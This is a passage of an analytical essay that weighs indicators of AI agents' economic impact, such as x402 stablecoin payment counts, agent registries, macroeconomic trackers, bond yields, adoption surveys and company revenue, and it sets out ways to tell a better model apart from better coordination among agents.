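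Most of the published totals come from organisations with an interest in the market. Levine is a partner at a16z crypto, which invests in crypto companies, though he argues for a much lower figure than the one in circulation. Visa, which is developing payment services for agents, paid for a joint report with the analytics company Artemis. TRM Labs and Chainalysis both sell blockchain analysis, and Chainalysis's figures appear in *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026). The x402 protocol's website, x402.org, displays a counter that Stablecoin Insider quotes in *How to Price an x402 API in USDC (2026)* (2026). *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides an academic count for the summer.

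| Source | Period | What it counts | Settlements | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x402.org, in Levine | 30 days, reported in March 2026 | the protocol's own counter | not stated | $24 million |
| Allium, in Levine | same 30 days | payments on the blockchain | not stated | about $3 million |
| Artemis, in Levine | same 30 days | after a wash-trading filter | not stated | $1.6 million |
| Visa and Artemis | May 2025 to 21 April 2026 | after removing wash and test activity | 109.6 million | $15.0 million |
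| Ling and colleagues | 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026 | all on Base | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
| Jin and colleagues | 30 days to early August 2026 | all on Base | 11.6 million | $0.64 million |
| x402.org, in Stablecoin Insider | 30 days to 24 August 2026 | the protocol's own counter | 75.4 million | $24.24 million |
| Hodge | May 2025 to September 2026 | all on Base, Solana and Polygon | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |
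| Chainalysis, in Grigera Naón | mid-2025 to third quarter of 2026 | running total on Base | over 138 million | not stated |

A Bloomberg report of 7 March made the $24 million figure well known, according to CryptoRank. The figure may have been out of date. The counter still showed about $24 million in August, and Vaughn, writing for the trade outlet Forkast, had already quoted the same 75.41 million transactions for "the last 30 days". A true 30-day total would be unlikely to stay the same for weeks. The transaction count would fit late 2025 better, since Ling and colleagues counted 64.3 million settlements on Base in November but an average of about 4.4 million per 30 days in the first half of 2026. If so, much of the gap between $24 million and $3 million exists because the two figures cover different periods.

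The drop from $3 million to $1.6 million comes from Artemis's filter, which flags wallets that pay themselves or cycle money between addresses. Four Pillars, a research firm, reports that the filter classified an average of 63.94% of transactions as "gamed" between 9 November 2025 and 7 February 2026, and 90.21% on the worst day. Artemis sensibly keeps the exact rules secret so that projects can't design around them, but this means nobody outside Artemis can check the adjusted figures.

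Different filters give very different results. After its adjustments, the Visa report counted 109.6 million transactions, over five times as many as Ling and colleagues left unattributed. The report covers more blockchains, but that probably doesn't explain so large a difference. Visa's count presumably includes many payments that Ling and colleagues classify as internal. Visa also describes the average payment as a fraction of a cent, although its totals imply about 14 cents.

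The Defiant's *Visa's Sheffield Pegs Adjusted x402 Volume at $19M* reports later figures from the same collaboration: adjusted volume was $19 million, and about 4,000 wallets accounted for roughly 90% of it. Even after filtering, a change in activity at a few thousand wallets could move the total.

Running totals can also hide a slowdown, because they never fall. Chainalysis's chart rises from about 1,500 payments in mid-2025 to more than 138 million, and the company's head of research told Grigera Naón that future growth was likely to be exponential. But 107 million of the 136.7 million settlements in the academic study took place in November and December 2025. Crowdfund Insider's *Chainalysis Shares Insights on Agentic Payments Reaching Key Milestone* reports that an earlier Chainalysis analysis had noted slower growth in early 2026.

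Chainalysis also reports that in late 2025, the median wallet made its first payment 73 days after its first deposit. By the third quarter of 2026, that delay was only 18 minutes. About 90% of qualifying active wallets received more money within 30 days, compared with 71% a year earlier. Grigera Naón interprets this as a sign that developers now fund continuing work instead of experiments. That may be right, but operators who fund many wallets and immediately start a script would produce the same figures. In one internal group that Ling and colleagues examined, the operator had the money back 16 seconds after funding a wallet.

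Jin and colleagues counted an average of 388,051 settlements a day in the summer, up from about 145,500 in the first half of the year. They call this an active market, with 16,892 buyers and 84,314 sellers. But Ling and colleagues had traced a jump of 395,309 daily settlements in June to one payer and one recipient. If that pair was still active in July, it could account for most of the summer's activity. The average payment had fallen to 5.5 cents.

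Databases can pass such errors on to other users. The analytics company Dune automatically labels these settlements as commerce between businesses, with "high" confidence. An economist who trusts the label would count lnpay's circular payments as trade.

### Registries where agents advertise

Before an agent can buy a skill, it has to find a seller and decide whether to trust that seller. Ling and colleagues found that Coinbase's catalogue listed 25,163 services on Base in June 2026, but only 811 recipients for the payments. Of these recipients, 624 had received a payment and 249 had earned at least $10. Two sellers used templates to produce 77% of the listings and earned about $2,234 between them.

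ERC-8004, a standard launched on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026, is a more ambitious attempt to solve the problem. It provides one registry where agents get an identity and list their services, another where clients rate them, and a third for independent checks of their work. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every identity and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. The third registry was not yet in operation.

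| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| With a valid file and a live service address | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid rating after removing them | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Together, the three blockchains had more than 173,000 registered agents, but only about 12,000 had a service that a client could try to use. Many registrations were empty placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% of registrations had no link to a description of the agent, and almost half were made in batches of up to 182.

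The ratings are even less useful. Most reviewers showed signs of a Sybil attack, in which one party uses many identities to pose as different people. The registry stops owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can get around this by opening another wallet. The median cost of faking or destroying a reputation was about 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains. Honest ratings are also hard to combine, because one client may rate an agent's uptime and another its success rate. Few ratings include evidence that the client ever used the agent.

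These results weaken Hodge's strict test, which accepts an entry in such a registry as evidence that a payer is an agent. They also pose a problem for the supervised market that Tomašev and colleagues propose, which needs a reliable identity for every agent. Because these identities cost almost nothing and nobody checks them, they are also weak evidence of what their owners can do.

Even so, registrations kept growing. By August 2026, Jin and colleagues had counted 386,665 identities across 26 blockchains, including 238,206 on BNB Smart Chain. That blockchain had one rating for every 20 identities, while Base had ten ratings per identity. However, the August identity counts for Base and Ethereum are lower than those Xiong and colleagues found in May. The later study took totals from a public interface instead of reading every registration, so the two studies may define an identity differently.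 Comparing counts over time would require a single definition.

Website traffic might reveal agents that neither register nor pay through a blockchain, but the evidence is thin. Stablecoin Insider reports that, according to Coinbase, agents generated more traffic than people on the documentation pages for Base in June 2026. Those pages are for software developers, who use coding agents far more than most people do. An agent may also load the same page dozens of times in one task, so traffic can grow much faster than the number of agents or the amount of useful work.

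### What the blockchain leaves out

Even a perfect filter would miss most of what agents buy. An agent that books a flight or manages a subscription for someone usually pays by card. Visa expects such purchases to stay on card networks and stablecoins to be used mainly for tiny payments between programs. Card companies and shops hold the records of card purchases, and an agent's purchase may look like any other unless the payment system marks it. Visa and several other companies are developing standards that could mark agents' purchases.

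Companies also buy a lot of software through ordinary billing. A firm whose agents make a million requests to a translation service in March may pay one invoice in April. The invoice shows the total cost but not which agent made each request, or whether one request led to another. The sellers Levine mentions accept cards as well as x402, so their blockchain receipts cover only part of their business.

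Some x402 payments no longer appear individually on the blockchain. In Circle's version for very small payments, the buyer signs each payment as usual, but Circle collects the signatures and settles only the net amounts in bulk. If one agent owes another $5 and the other owes it $4, a single transfer of $1 can replace hundreds of payments. The settlement count would then fall even if the agents were trading more. Bugs can also leave work out of the count. Jin and colleagues found a developer's report of a server that could run a paid job without completing the settlement.

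Agents inside one company usually have no reason to pay each other. When Anthropic's group of Claude agents worked on an AI safety problem in April 2026, they shared hypotheses and results freely. An orchestrator that assigns work to 50 agents on the same company account produces messages and computing costs, but no payments between agents. A network like this could become much more capable without adding any payments to the blockchain.

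## Do economic statistics and financial markets give early warning?

Payment records miss most of the work that agents do inside companies. National statistics eventually reflect that work, because a company that produces more with fewer staff reports different sales, wages and investment. Economists have therefore searched these statistics for signs that AI is transforming the economy. They have also searched bond prices for signs that investors expect it to.

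### Nordhaus's six indicators

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the Nobel laureate economist William Nordhaus proposed six indicators of an approaching singularity, which he defines as a point after which improvements in computing and AI make economic growth accelerate sharply. In the 2017 version of the paper, he set the threshold at growth of 20% a year. The US economy currently grows by 2% or 3% a year.

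Cheaper computing doesn't necessarily speed up growth, because production also needs labour, energy and materials. Nordhaus argues that the outcome depends on how easily firms can replace those inputs with computing, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If the price of computing halves while wages stay the same, firms with an elasticity of 1.25 use about 2.4 times as much computing per worker, so their spending on computing rises relative to their spending on labour. With an elasticity of 0.8, they use only about 1.7 times as much, and that ratio falls.

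An elasticity above one can start a feedback loop. In Nordhaus's model, output grows at this rate:

*g*(output) = *α* × *g*(effective capital) + (1 − *α*) × *g*(labour)

Here *g* is annual growth in output, effective capital is the stock of computing capital adjusted for its quality, and *α* is capital's share of national income. If effective capital grows by 12% a year and labour doesn't grow, output grows by 4.8% when *α* is 40% and by 9.6% when *α* is 80%. Faster growth funds more capital, which raises *α* further. Nordhaus simulated an economy with an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of 1.25 and capital that improves by 10% a year. After about 70 years, growth exceeded the range of his chart.

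The six indicators follow from this model, apart from the last, which checks whether official statistics are missing the acceleration.

| Indicator | What Nordhaus would expect near a singularity | His result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour | Above one | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth | Rising | Negative |
| Capital's share of income | Rising towards 100% | Positive |
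| Ratio of capital to output | Rising faster and faster | Negative |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rising towards 100% | Positive |
| Productivity growth that official accounts miss | Rising | Negative |

Both positive results were weak. Capital's share of income had risen by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000. At that pace, it would not reach 80%, the level at which growth passed 20% in the simulation, until around 2100. Nordhaus added that economists didn't understand the rise well, and that some attributed much of it to housing or measurement errors.

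### How Stanford updates the indicators

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Transformation Tracker* makes this exercise monthly. The lab kept productivity growth, capital's share of income and information capital's share of all capital. It dropped the elasticity of substitution and uncounted productivity growth because it couldn't find regular, reliable estimates. It also dropped the ratio of capital to output, which could move either way. The ratio may rise at first if machines accumulate before they raise output much, then fall if each machine produces more and more once machines can do nearly all the work.

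The lab uses 12 series, including three that measure information capital and seven others that it added. Two of the added series estimate the share of a product's price that goes to the owners of capital, including those at every supplier. If a server costs $1,000 and $600 ends up with the owners of machines, buildings and software, the share is 60%. A share of 100% would mean that machines were making machines without any paid labour.

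To grade a series, the researchers check whether it is unusually high compared with what its own past would predict:

1. They fit a straight-line trend to the data, usually from 1997 to 2019. A year above the trend often follows another year above it, so their model allows for errors that persist over time.
2. They use the model to generate many artificial histories and fit a new trend to each, which accounts for the uncertainty in the original trend.
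3. They simulate the years after 2019 as if the trend had gone flat in 2010.
4. They compare the latest one-year average of the real data with the simulated averages.

A series counts as strong evidence of transformation if it is at or above the 95th percentile of the simulations, mild evidence if it is between the 80th and 95th, and contradictory evidence if it is at or below the 20th. Any other series is neutral.

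| Grade on 1 July 2026 | Series |
|---|---|
| Strong | capital's share of income; software and research as a share of private fixed assets |
| Mild | 10-year real interest rate; computing equipment as a share of all equipment; software's share of software and research; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | growth in output, labour productivity, total factor productivity and energy use; capital's share of the price of electronics; the highest such share in any sector |

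The lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". If every trend had gone flat in 2010, about 2.4 of the 12 series would still reach at least the 80th percentile by chance. Six did, but the series aren't independent. Two of the six include software, for example, so a software boom raises both.

An earlier edition, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Takeoff Tracker*, gave the same grades except that it rated the real interest rate neutral. In both editions, the lab comments that rates are elevated but not decisively outside their historical range, so the new grade may reflect a small move across the 80th percentile.

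### Do the strong grades reflect AI?

The two strong grades are poor evidence of a recent change, because both series were rising long before current AI systems existed. The lab describes both as continuing their historical upward trends. The two series also closely match the two indicators that Nordhaus found weakly positive in 2017.

Freezing the trend at its 2010 level can make an old trend look like strong evidence. Suppose a share rises by 0.3 percentage points every year, and the simulated values have a standard deviation of 2 points. By 2022, the share is 3.6 points above its 2010 level, or 1.8 standard deviations, which puts it at about the 96th percentile. The lab would grade it as strong evidence in the year ChatGPT appeared, even though the trend had not changed since 2010.

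The lab chose this method because it considers a persistent trend to be evidence in itself. That is reasonable for judging whether the economy has been moving towards automation for decades. A better way to detect a recent effect of AI would be to extend the old trend to the present and check whether the data have risen above it.

The method can also miss a real change. A series that fell during the 2010s must exceed its 2010 level to get a positive grade, so the grade might stay neutral for years even if AI reversed the decline. One-year averages add about six months of delay. The neutral grades for productivity are also hard to interpret because the productivity J-curve can mask early gains.

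### Why expectations of AI might raise interest rates

Investors can react to a technology years before it affects output. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates would rise sharply if investors expected transformative AI. They define transformative AI as AI that either raises world economic growth above 30% a year or causes human extinction. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer soon or to die soon, and when people save less, borrowers have to offer higher rates.

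Economists express this idea with the Ramsey rule, to which one can add the risk of extinction:

*r* = *ρ* + *δ* + *γg*

The real interest rate depends on people's impatience, the yearly risk of extinction, expected growth in consumption, and how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer (*γ*). If impatience is 1%, *γ* is 1 and there is no risk of extinction, then growth of 2% gives a rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives a rate of 31%. An extinction risk of 10% a year would add ten percentage points.

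Interest rates rise whether investors expect AI to go very well or very badly. Share prices are harder to interpret, because extinction would make shares worthless while growth could raise profits. Even the effect of growth alone on share prices is unclear, since the higher interest rates that come with it reduce the present value of future profits.

Chow and colleagues found that in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. The periods overlap heavily, so the data contain less independent evidence than the number of points suggests. The researchers also found a link between growth expectations and real rates in survey data from 89 countries. When they first published their argument online, 30- to 50-year real rates were low, so they concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or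 markets were badly wrong.

The argument is better for ruling out that investors confidently expect transformative AI than for detecting that they give it a modest probability. Suppose investors see a 10% chance that within 30 years money will be worthless to them, because they will be either dead or living in complete abundance. A 30-year bond would lose about 10% of its value, which would raise its yield by about 0.35 percentage points. A 50% chance would raise the yield by about 2.3 points. An observer could easily mistake the smaller rise for an ordinary market movement.

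In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin considers interest rates a check on extreme forecasts, such as 30% growth within five or ten years. It would be hard to tell from them whether markets expect 5% growth, even though growth that fast would be astounding by American standards.

### Why rates might fall instead

Bond prices don't fit the simple theory well. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) studied US government bonds around 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released major models. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

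The researchers used forecasts from the website Metaculus to separate good news about AI progress from bad. They classed a release as good news if the median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around the release date. The fall in yields was statistically significant only for these releases, so yields fell most clearly when the simple theory would predict a rise. The pattern held when the researchers dropped any one, two or three releases.

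In a basic economic model, the average fall would mean that a release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year. It could also mean that the yearly probability of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or complete abundance, fell by about 0.1 percentage points. It would be strange if a better AI model made investors expect slower growth, although it might reassure some of them about the risks.

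Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations compatible with faster growth. If the gains from AI go mainly to shareholders, the households whose savings set the price of safe bonds may expect to consume less, and save more. Wealthy shareholders may also save much of what they gain. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Lustig and Paron propose a third explanation, that AI improves the government's finances and so makes its bonds safer.

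The uneven distribution of gains could have a large effect on interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by the economist Caleb Maresca, which models growth rising from 2% to 11% while the risk-free interest rate falls to near zero. But in an earlier model, Maresca (2025) found that households would compete to build up wealth before AI arrived, which could push interest rates up well before any breakthrough. The direction of the effect thus depends on assumptions about who owns what, which can't be inferred from a bond yield.

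A further objection, raised in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), is that economic growth can bring new goods as well as more of the existing ones. For instance, if people expected AI to produce a treatment that added healthy decades to their lives, they might save more to afford it.

Yields also seem to depend on how a company releases its model. In Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download. If that result holds up, two equally capable models could move yields in opposite directions.

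### Real interest rates in November 2026

Real interest rates have risen considerably. On 23 November, the yields on inflation-protected US government bonds were 2.78% for ten years and 3.19% for thirty years, according to *US-Anleihen* (2026), a German market report. The thirty-year yield was 2.75% at the end of March, when Halperin called it the highest in 20 or 25 years. At an auction on 19 November, the ten-year yield was 2.903%, the highest at such an auction since July 2002.

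These rates are far below what we would expect if investors were confident of explosive growth. Together, the ten- and thirty-year yields imply an average real rate of about 3.4% for the twenty years from 2036. Ten-year yields were higher in January 2000, when they reached 4.41%, and no economic transformation followed.

Inflation and central bank policy could explain much of the recent rise. *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026) reports that US consumer prices were 3.8% higher in October than a year earlier, and that investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise its rate in December. EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026) reports that the ten-year real yield rose from 2.63% to 2.92% between 6 and 16 November. A ten-day move of that size is larger than the typical effect of a model release, so a single reading is very noisy.

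The longer rise in real interest rates is harder to explain. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) studied the natural real rate, the short-term rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. Many estimates put it about one percentage point higher than in 2020. They added up the rate's movements in three-day windows around AI releases and found a total fall of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points. News about government budgets accounted for about 20% of the rise, and news from the Federal Reserve's meetings accounted for none of it.

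This is decent evidence that model releases didn't cause the rise. It doesn't rule out AI altogether, because investors also learn about AI from earnings reports, their own work and rumours, which aren't tied to release dates. AI companies may also be raising rates by borrowing to build data centres. Halperin mentions one example, a bond of roughly $27 billion issued by Meta. Such borrowing reflects what companies hope AI will do, which may be quite different from what it can do.

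### Business surveys and young workers

Surveys and payroll records come out sooner than most national accounts. The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they use AI. About 18% did in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026. The Bureau changed its question before November 2025, so these two figures can be compared with each other but not with older ones. A broader question can raise measured adoption even if no business changes how it uses AI.

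The survey counts firms, regardless of their size or how much they use AI. Suppose one firm has 910 employees and nine others have 10 each. If only the large firm uses AI, adoption is 10% of firms, but 91% of employees work at a firm that uses it. The survey would also count a bakery that writes its menus with ChatGPT the same as a bank that runs thousands of agents. A firm that has already answered yes therefore can't raise the figure by doing more with better agents.

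Surveys of workers disagree on whether AI use at work is rising or falling. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* cites one recent survey in which the use of generative AI for work fell, and two others in which it continued to rise towards 50%. Given this disagreement, a change of a few points in any one survey is weak evidence that AI use has changed, and even weaker evidence that capability has changed.

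Employment records avoid the problem of asking people what counts as AI. Pulse 2.0's *Stanford Digital Economy Lab Launches AI Economic Indicators Platform* describes how Stanford researchers use anonymised payroll data from the company ADP to compare occupations with different exposure to AI. In an August 2026 update to their study *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement of workers overall.

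The 19% gap measures employment in the exposed group relative to the comparison group, so it doesn't mean that 19% of these young workers lost their jobs. The gap would be 19% if employment fell by 11% in the exposed group and grew by 10% in the comparison group. Some of the gap may come from companies hiring fewer beginners without dismissing anyone.

Remote work, rather than AI, may explain why young workers are falling behind in the jobs most exposed to AI. Many of these jobs, such as programming, are easy to do from home, and companies with remote staff may avoid hiring beginners because they are harder to train remotely. Researchers could test this by looking at exposed jobs that people do on site, such as hotel reception. If young workers are falling behind there too, remote work can't be the whole explanation.

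Even if AI caused the gap, its size would not measure what AI can do. An employer might stop hiring juniors because agents already do their work, or because she expects agents to do it in two years. If she were wrong, the gap would shrink again even as the technology kept improving.

### What AI companies' revenue can show

Revenue has an advantage over surveys because it measures what customers pay for rather than what they say they find useful. AI companies usually describe it with a run rate, which is revenue from a short recent period scaled up to a full year. OpenAI's chief financial officer has confirmed the company's 2025 figure, but more recent figures for both OpenAI and Anthropic come from press reports.

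| Company | Period | Run rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $6 billion | company |
| OpenAI | 2025 | over $20 billion | company |
| OpenAI | reported 13 August 2026 | over $40 billion | press report |
| OpenAI | reported 29 September 2026 | near $70 billion | Axios, unnamed sources; unconfirmed |
| Anthropic | end of July 2026 | over $65 billion | Reuters, one unnamed source; unconfirmed |

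If both 2026 figures for OpenAI were right and current when they appeared, its run rate rose by up to 75% in under seven weeks. That is possible, but the figures may cover different kinds of revenue, or the August figure may already have been out of date when it was published. Run rates also exaggerate unusual months. A single payment of $500 million adds $6 billion to a run rate based on that month.

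The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, has tried to map revenue onto capability. It estimates that revenue rises about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines many test results into one score. The estimate works out to this formula:

points gained = 15 × log₁₀(new revenue ÷ old revenue)

A doubling of revenue corresponds to about 4.5 points on the index. The best score has recently risen by about 15 points a year, so if this relationship holds, revenue should grow about tenfold a year.

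Individual companies can differ greatly from that. Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold in 2025, according to Halperin, which corresponds to 15 points. OpenAI's run rate grew a little more than threefold, which corresponds to only about 8. Anthropic's models probably did not improve twice as fast as OpenAI's. A smaller company can grow tenfold by winning customers from competitors, so an analyst would need the whole industry's revenue to remove this effect.

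Industry revenue still depends on prices. If a model becomes twice as efficient and its maker halves the price, customers can do twice as much work for the same money, and revenue doesn't change. Competition can also lower prices without any gain in efficiency. When a rival releases a free model of similar quality, other companies may have to charge less, and revenue may fall even as people do more with AI.

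Computing supply also limits how much companies can sell. According to the French outlet Clubic, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that revenue and usage grew at an annualised rate of about 80-fold in the first quarter of 2026, while the company had planned capacity for tenfold growth. An 80-fold annual rate is roughly a tripling each quarter. On the AI Futures Project's mapping, a full year at that rate would be about 29 points, twice the index's usual pace. When demand exceeds supply by this much, revenue growth may depend more on when new data centres open than on what the models can do.

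The mapping also ties revenue to a score that comes from tests, although the reason for watching revenue is to find capabilities that tests miss. Revenue that grew much faster than the index predicted could indicate such a capability, for example if customers had learned to connect ordinary models into far more productive teams. But a price rise or a new data centre could have the same effect on revenue. Separating these causes would require figures on prices, the amount of work sold and unused computing capacity, which the companies don't publish regularly.

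## Can the indicators tell a capable network from a capable model?

Usage, completed projects, payments and productivity, like revenue, would all rise if models improved, if agents learned to work together, or if people made more use of the agents they already had. Before treating such a rise as evidence of collective capability, an analyst has to work out how much of it came from agents working together.

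### Five causes of the same rise

The amount of work that agents finish is the product of two numbers:

finished jobs = jobs attempted × completion rate

Adoption determines how many jobs the agents attempt. The share they complete depends on the model, how the agents divide and check the work, how much computing they use, and how much people help.

Suppose a company's agents finished 40 of 200 jobs in January and 160 of 500 in June. Finished jobs quadrupled because the agents attempted 2.5 times as many jobs and their completion rate rose 1.6-fold, from 20% to 32%. Adoption therefore contributed more than everything else combined. Any of the other four causes could explain the higher completion rate, and so could a switch to easier jobs.

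Many indicators don't allow even this first step. A count of tokens or x402 settlements doesn't show how many jobs the agents attempted or how many they finished.

### A two-by-two comparison

The simplest way to separate the effect of a model from the effect of a team is to test an old and a new model, each as a single agent and as a team. The completion rates in this example are invented:

| | Single agent | Team of agents |
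|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 24% |
| New model | 35% | 52% |

From the old single agent to the new team, the completion rate rises by 32 percentage points, which split into three parts:

- **New model alone:** 35 − 20 = 15 points
- **Team alone:** 24 − 20 = 4 points
- **Combination:** 52 − 35 − 24 + 20 = 13 points

If the first two effects just added together, the new team would complete 39% of the jobs, but it completes 52%. Statisticians call the extra 13 points an interaction, because they appear only when the new model works in a team. This could happen if a reviewing agent caught most mistakes only when it used the new model.

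Someone who saw only the 20% and the 52% could not work out any of these parts. Even with all four numbers, the team's contribution depends on the order of events. The team added 4 points if the company introduced it before the new model, and 17 points if the company introduced it afterward. Both figures are correct, so a claim about the effect of teamwork has to specify which model the team used.

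The size of the combination effect also depends on whether gains are added or multiplied. The new model multiplies the single agent's completion rate by 1.75, and the team multiplies the old model's by 1.2. If the last number in the table were 42% instead of 52%, the combination effect would be 3 points when gains are added but zero when they are multiplied, since 20% × 1.75 × 1.2 = 42%. A small combination effect may therefore result only from the choice of scale.

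Measuring the combination effect takes a lot of data. If each of the four completion rates came from a separate sample of 240 projects, the standard error of the effect would be about 5.8 points, so the 95% interval around 13 points would run from roughly 2 to 24 points. Using the same projects in all four tests would probably narrow the interval.

### More computing can look like teamwork

The two-by-two comparison still mixes organisation with computing, because a team usually uses more computing than a single agent. A single agent could also use that computing, for example by attempting the problem several times and choosing its most common answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, splits the apparent benefit of a team accordingly:

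team − single run = (team − single agents with the same budget) + (single agents with the same budget − single run)

The first bracket is the effect of coordination and the second is the effect of computing. Agents that vote without reading each other's answers count as single agents here, since they don't communicate.

He illustrates the split with an earlier study by Choi and colleagues, covering 14 combinations of model and benchmark. A single run answered 67.0% of questions correctly on average. A simple vote on five agents' answers before they debated got 74.7%, and after the debate the agents got 71.5%. Extra computing therefore added about 7.6 points, and the debate then removed about 3.1 of them. Comparing only the single run with the result after debate makes debate appear to help by 4.5 points.

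That comparison was generous to the debate, which used more computing than the vote. When *K* agents debate for *T* rounds and read each other's latest answers, the debate uses as many tokens as this number of single runs:

*KT* + (*T* − 1) × *K*(*K* − 1) × *r*

Here *r* is the answer's share of the tokens in a single run. If the question and answer are equally long, *r* is 0.5, and five agents debating for two rounds use as many tokens as 20 single runs.

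Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also audited nine published studies. In 123 comparisons, a team beat a single run in which the model always picked the likeliest next token. In 53 of these, the advantage disappeared when the team was compared with repeated sampling instead. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) tested three families of models on questions that require linking several facts, giving single agents and teams equal budgets of thinking tokens. They similarly conclude that extra computing explains many of the reported advantages of teams.

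These results are good evidence against crediting every successful team with collective capability. They are weaker evidence against patchwork AGI, because that hypothesis is about agents with different tools and skills. In many such tests, every agent receives the same question and information, so the agents can't tell each other anything they couldn't have worked out alone with more time.

A group can be much more capable than its members when each holds different information. Suppose three agents each hold a secret digit, 0 or 1, and must say whether the sum is odd. One agent or any two together can only guess, but all three together can answer with certainty. Tests of individuals and pairs would show no ability. Current agents don't necessarily make use of divided information, though. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi divided the evidence between agents, debate did better than a baseline with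 a smaller budget but worse than random guessing among four choices.

Tran and Kiela predict that teams become competitive when a single agent can't make good use of all the text in its context. This might happen in long projects with many files, so results from short questions may not apply to them.

Tests of single models have a related problem, because higher spending on running a model can look like a better model if the test ignores cost. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, the philosopher wrote in February 2026 that he wouldn't be surprised if METR's time horizons kept rising partly because of such spending.

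### Why the Remote Labor Index can't be split this way

The best completion rate on the Remote Labor Index has risen a lot, but the decomposition is hard to do there because the Center for AI Safety changed the scaffold at the same time as the models for the July 2026 results. It ran Anthropic's models in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex, and added a tool for operating graphical programs by taking screenshots, clicking and typing. The new set-up also included larger budgets, a second agent that criticised the work, and a graphics processor for projects that needed one.

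The published results therefore only cover older models in older scaffolds and newer models in newer ones, so nobody can calculate the effect of the team or of combining it with a newer model. The Center for AI Safety found the critic especially useful but gave no figure for its effect.

Comparing Opus 4.8 with Fable 5 comes closer to isolating the model, because both ran in the new scaffold. Fable 5's completion rate was about 7.5 points higher. It also had three times the budget in dollars, but its tokens cost more, so the difference in computing was probably less than threefold. Even apart from the budget, the 7.5 points measure the better model's effect inside a team. The equivalent comparison in the invented example is between 24% and 52%, a difference that includes the effect of combining the better model with a team as well as the effect of the model alone.

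The missing tests are feasible. The Center could run Opus 4.6 with the critic and Fable 5 without it on the same 240 projects, which would take 1,440 judgments with three evaluators per attempt. It would also need to test Fable 5 with the critic's share of the budget and let it check its own work. If Fable 5 did as well this way as it did with the critic, the benefit would come from the extra computing and checking, and a second agent would be unnecessary.

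Usage data such as Anthropic's autonomy scores can't replace these tests, because users choose the product themselves.

### Separating competence from coordination

Another approach is to look for effects that only one of the causes would produce. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) of Google DeepMind offer a way to do this in *Organizing Intelligence*, which models an economy where people and AI agents form firms. The model distinguishes competence, or how well a firm's members do their tasks, from coordination, which determines how productivity changes as the firm grows.

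In their example, each firm needs both coding and writing. A coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer has the opposite scores. The firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its members' average scores, *a* and *b*:

competence = 2 ÷ (1/*a* + 1/*b*)

This formula penalises a weak skill heavily. A coder or a writer alone has a competence of only 1.8. A firm with equal numbers of each averages 5 in both skills and has a competence of 5. An AI agent that scored 4 at both would be more competent than any single person but less competent than the mixed firm.

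The example also has coordinators, who score 1 at both tasks and would rank last in any individual test. Adding two of them to twelve specialists raises total output from 165.3 to 182.0, because the specialists then work together better. A test of an orchestrator's own skills could miss its value in the same way.

Larger firms can divide work more finely, but their members also have more colleagues to coordinate with. In the example, output per worker is highest at this size:

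best size = 1.75 ÷ (1 − coordination) − 1

In this model, better coordination makes larger firms work better. A firm whose members have an average coordination of 0.75 does best with six workers, and at 0.95 the best size is 34. Above 1, output per worker keeps rising as the firm grows. Better task skills make a firm more productive without changing its best size, because competence doesn't appear in the formula for that size.

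Imas and colleagues propose measuring how output grows with the number of identical AI copies when each copy gets a fixed amount of computing. Suppose output is proportional to the number of copies raised to some power. The table below uses invented numbers to compare two changes from a starting power of 0.5. In one, the model becomes twice as productive. In the other, better coordination raises the power to 0.75.

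| Number of copies | Original output | Better model | Better coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 16 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 256 | 16 | 32 | 64 |

With 16 copies, the two improvements look identical. Measurements at other sizes can distinguish them, because a better model helps equally at every size while better coordination helps large groups most. Ordinary indicators are like a single row of this table with the number of copies unknown.

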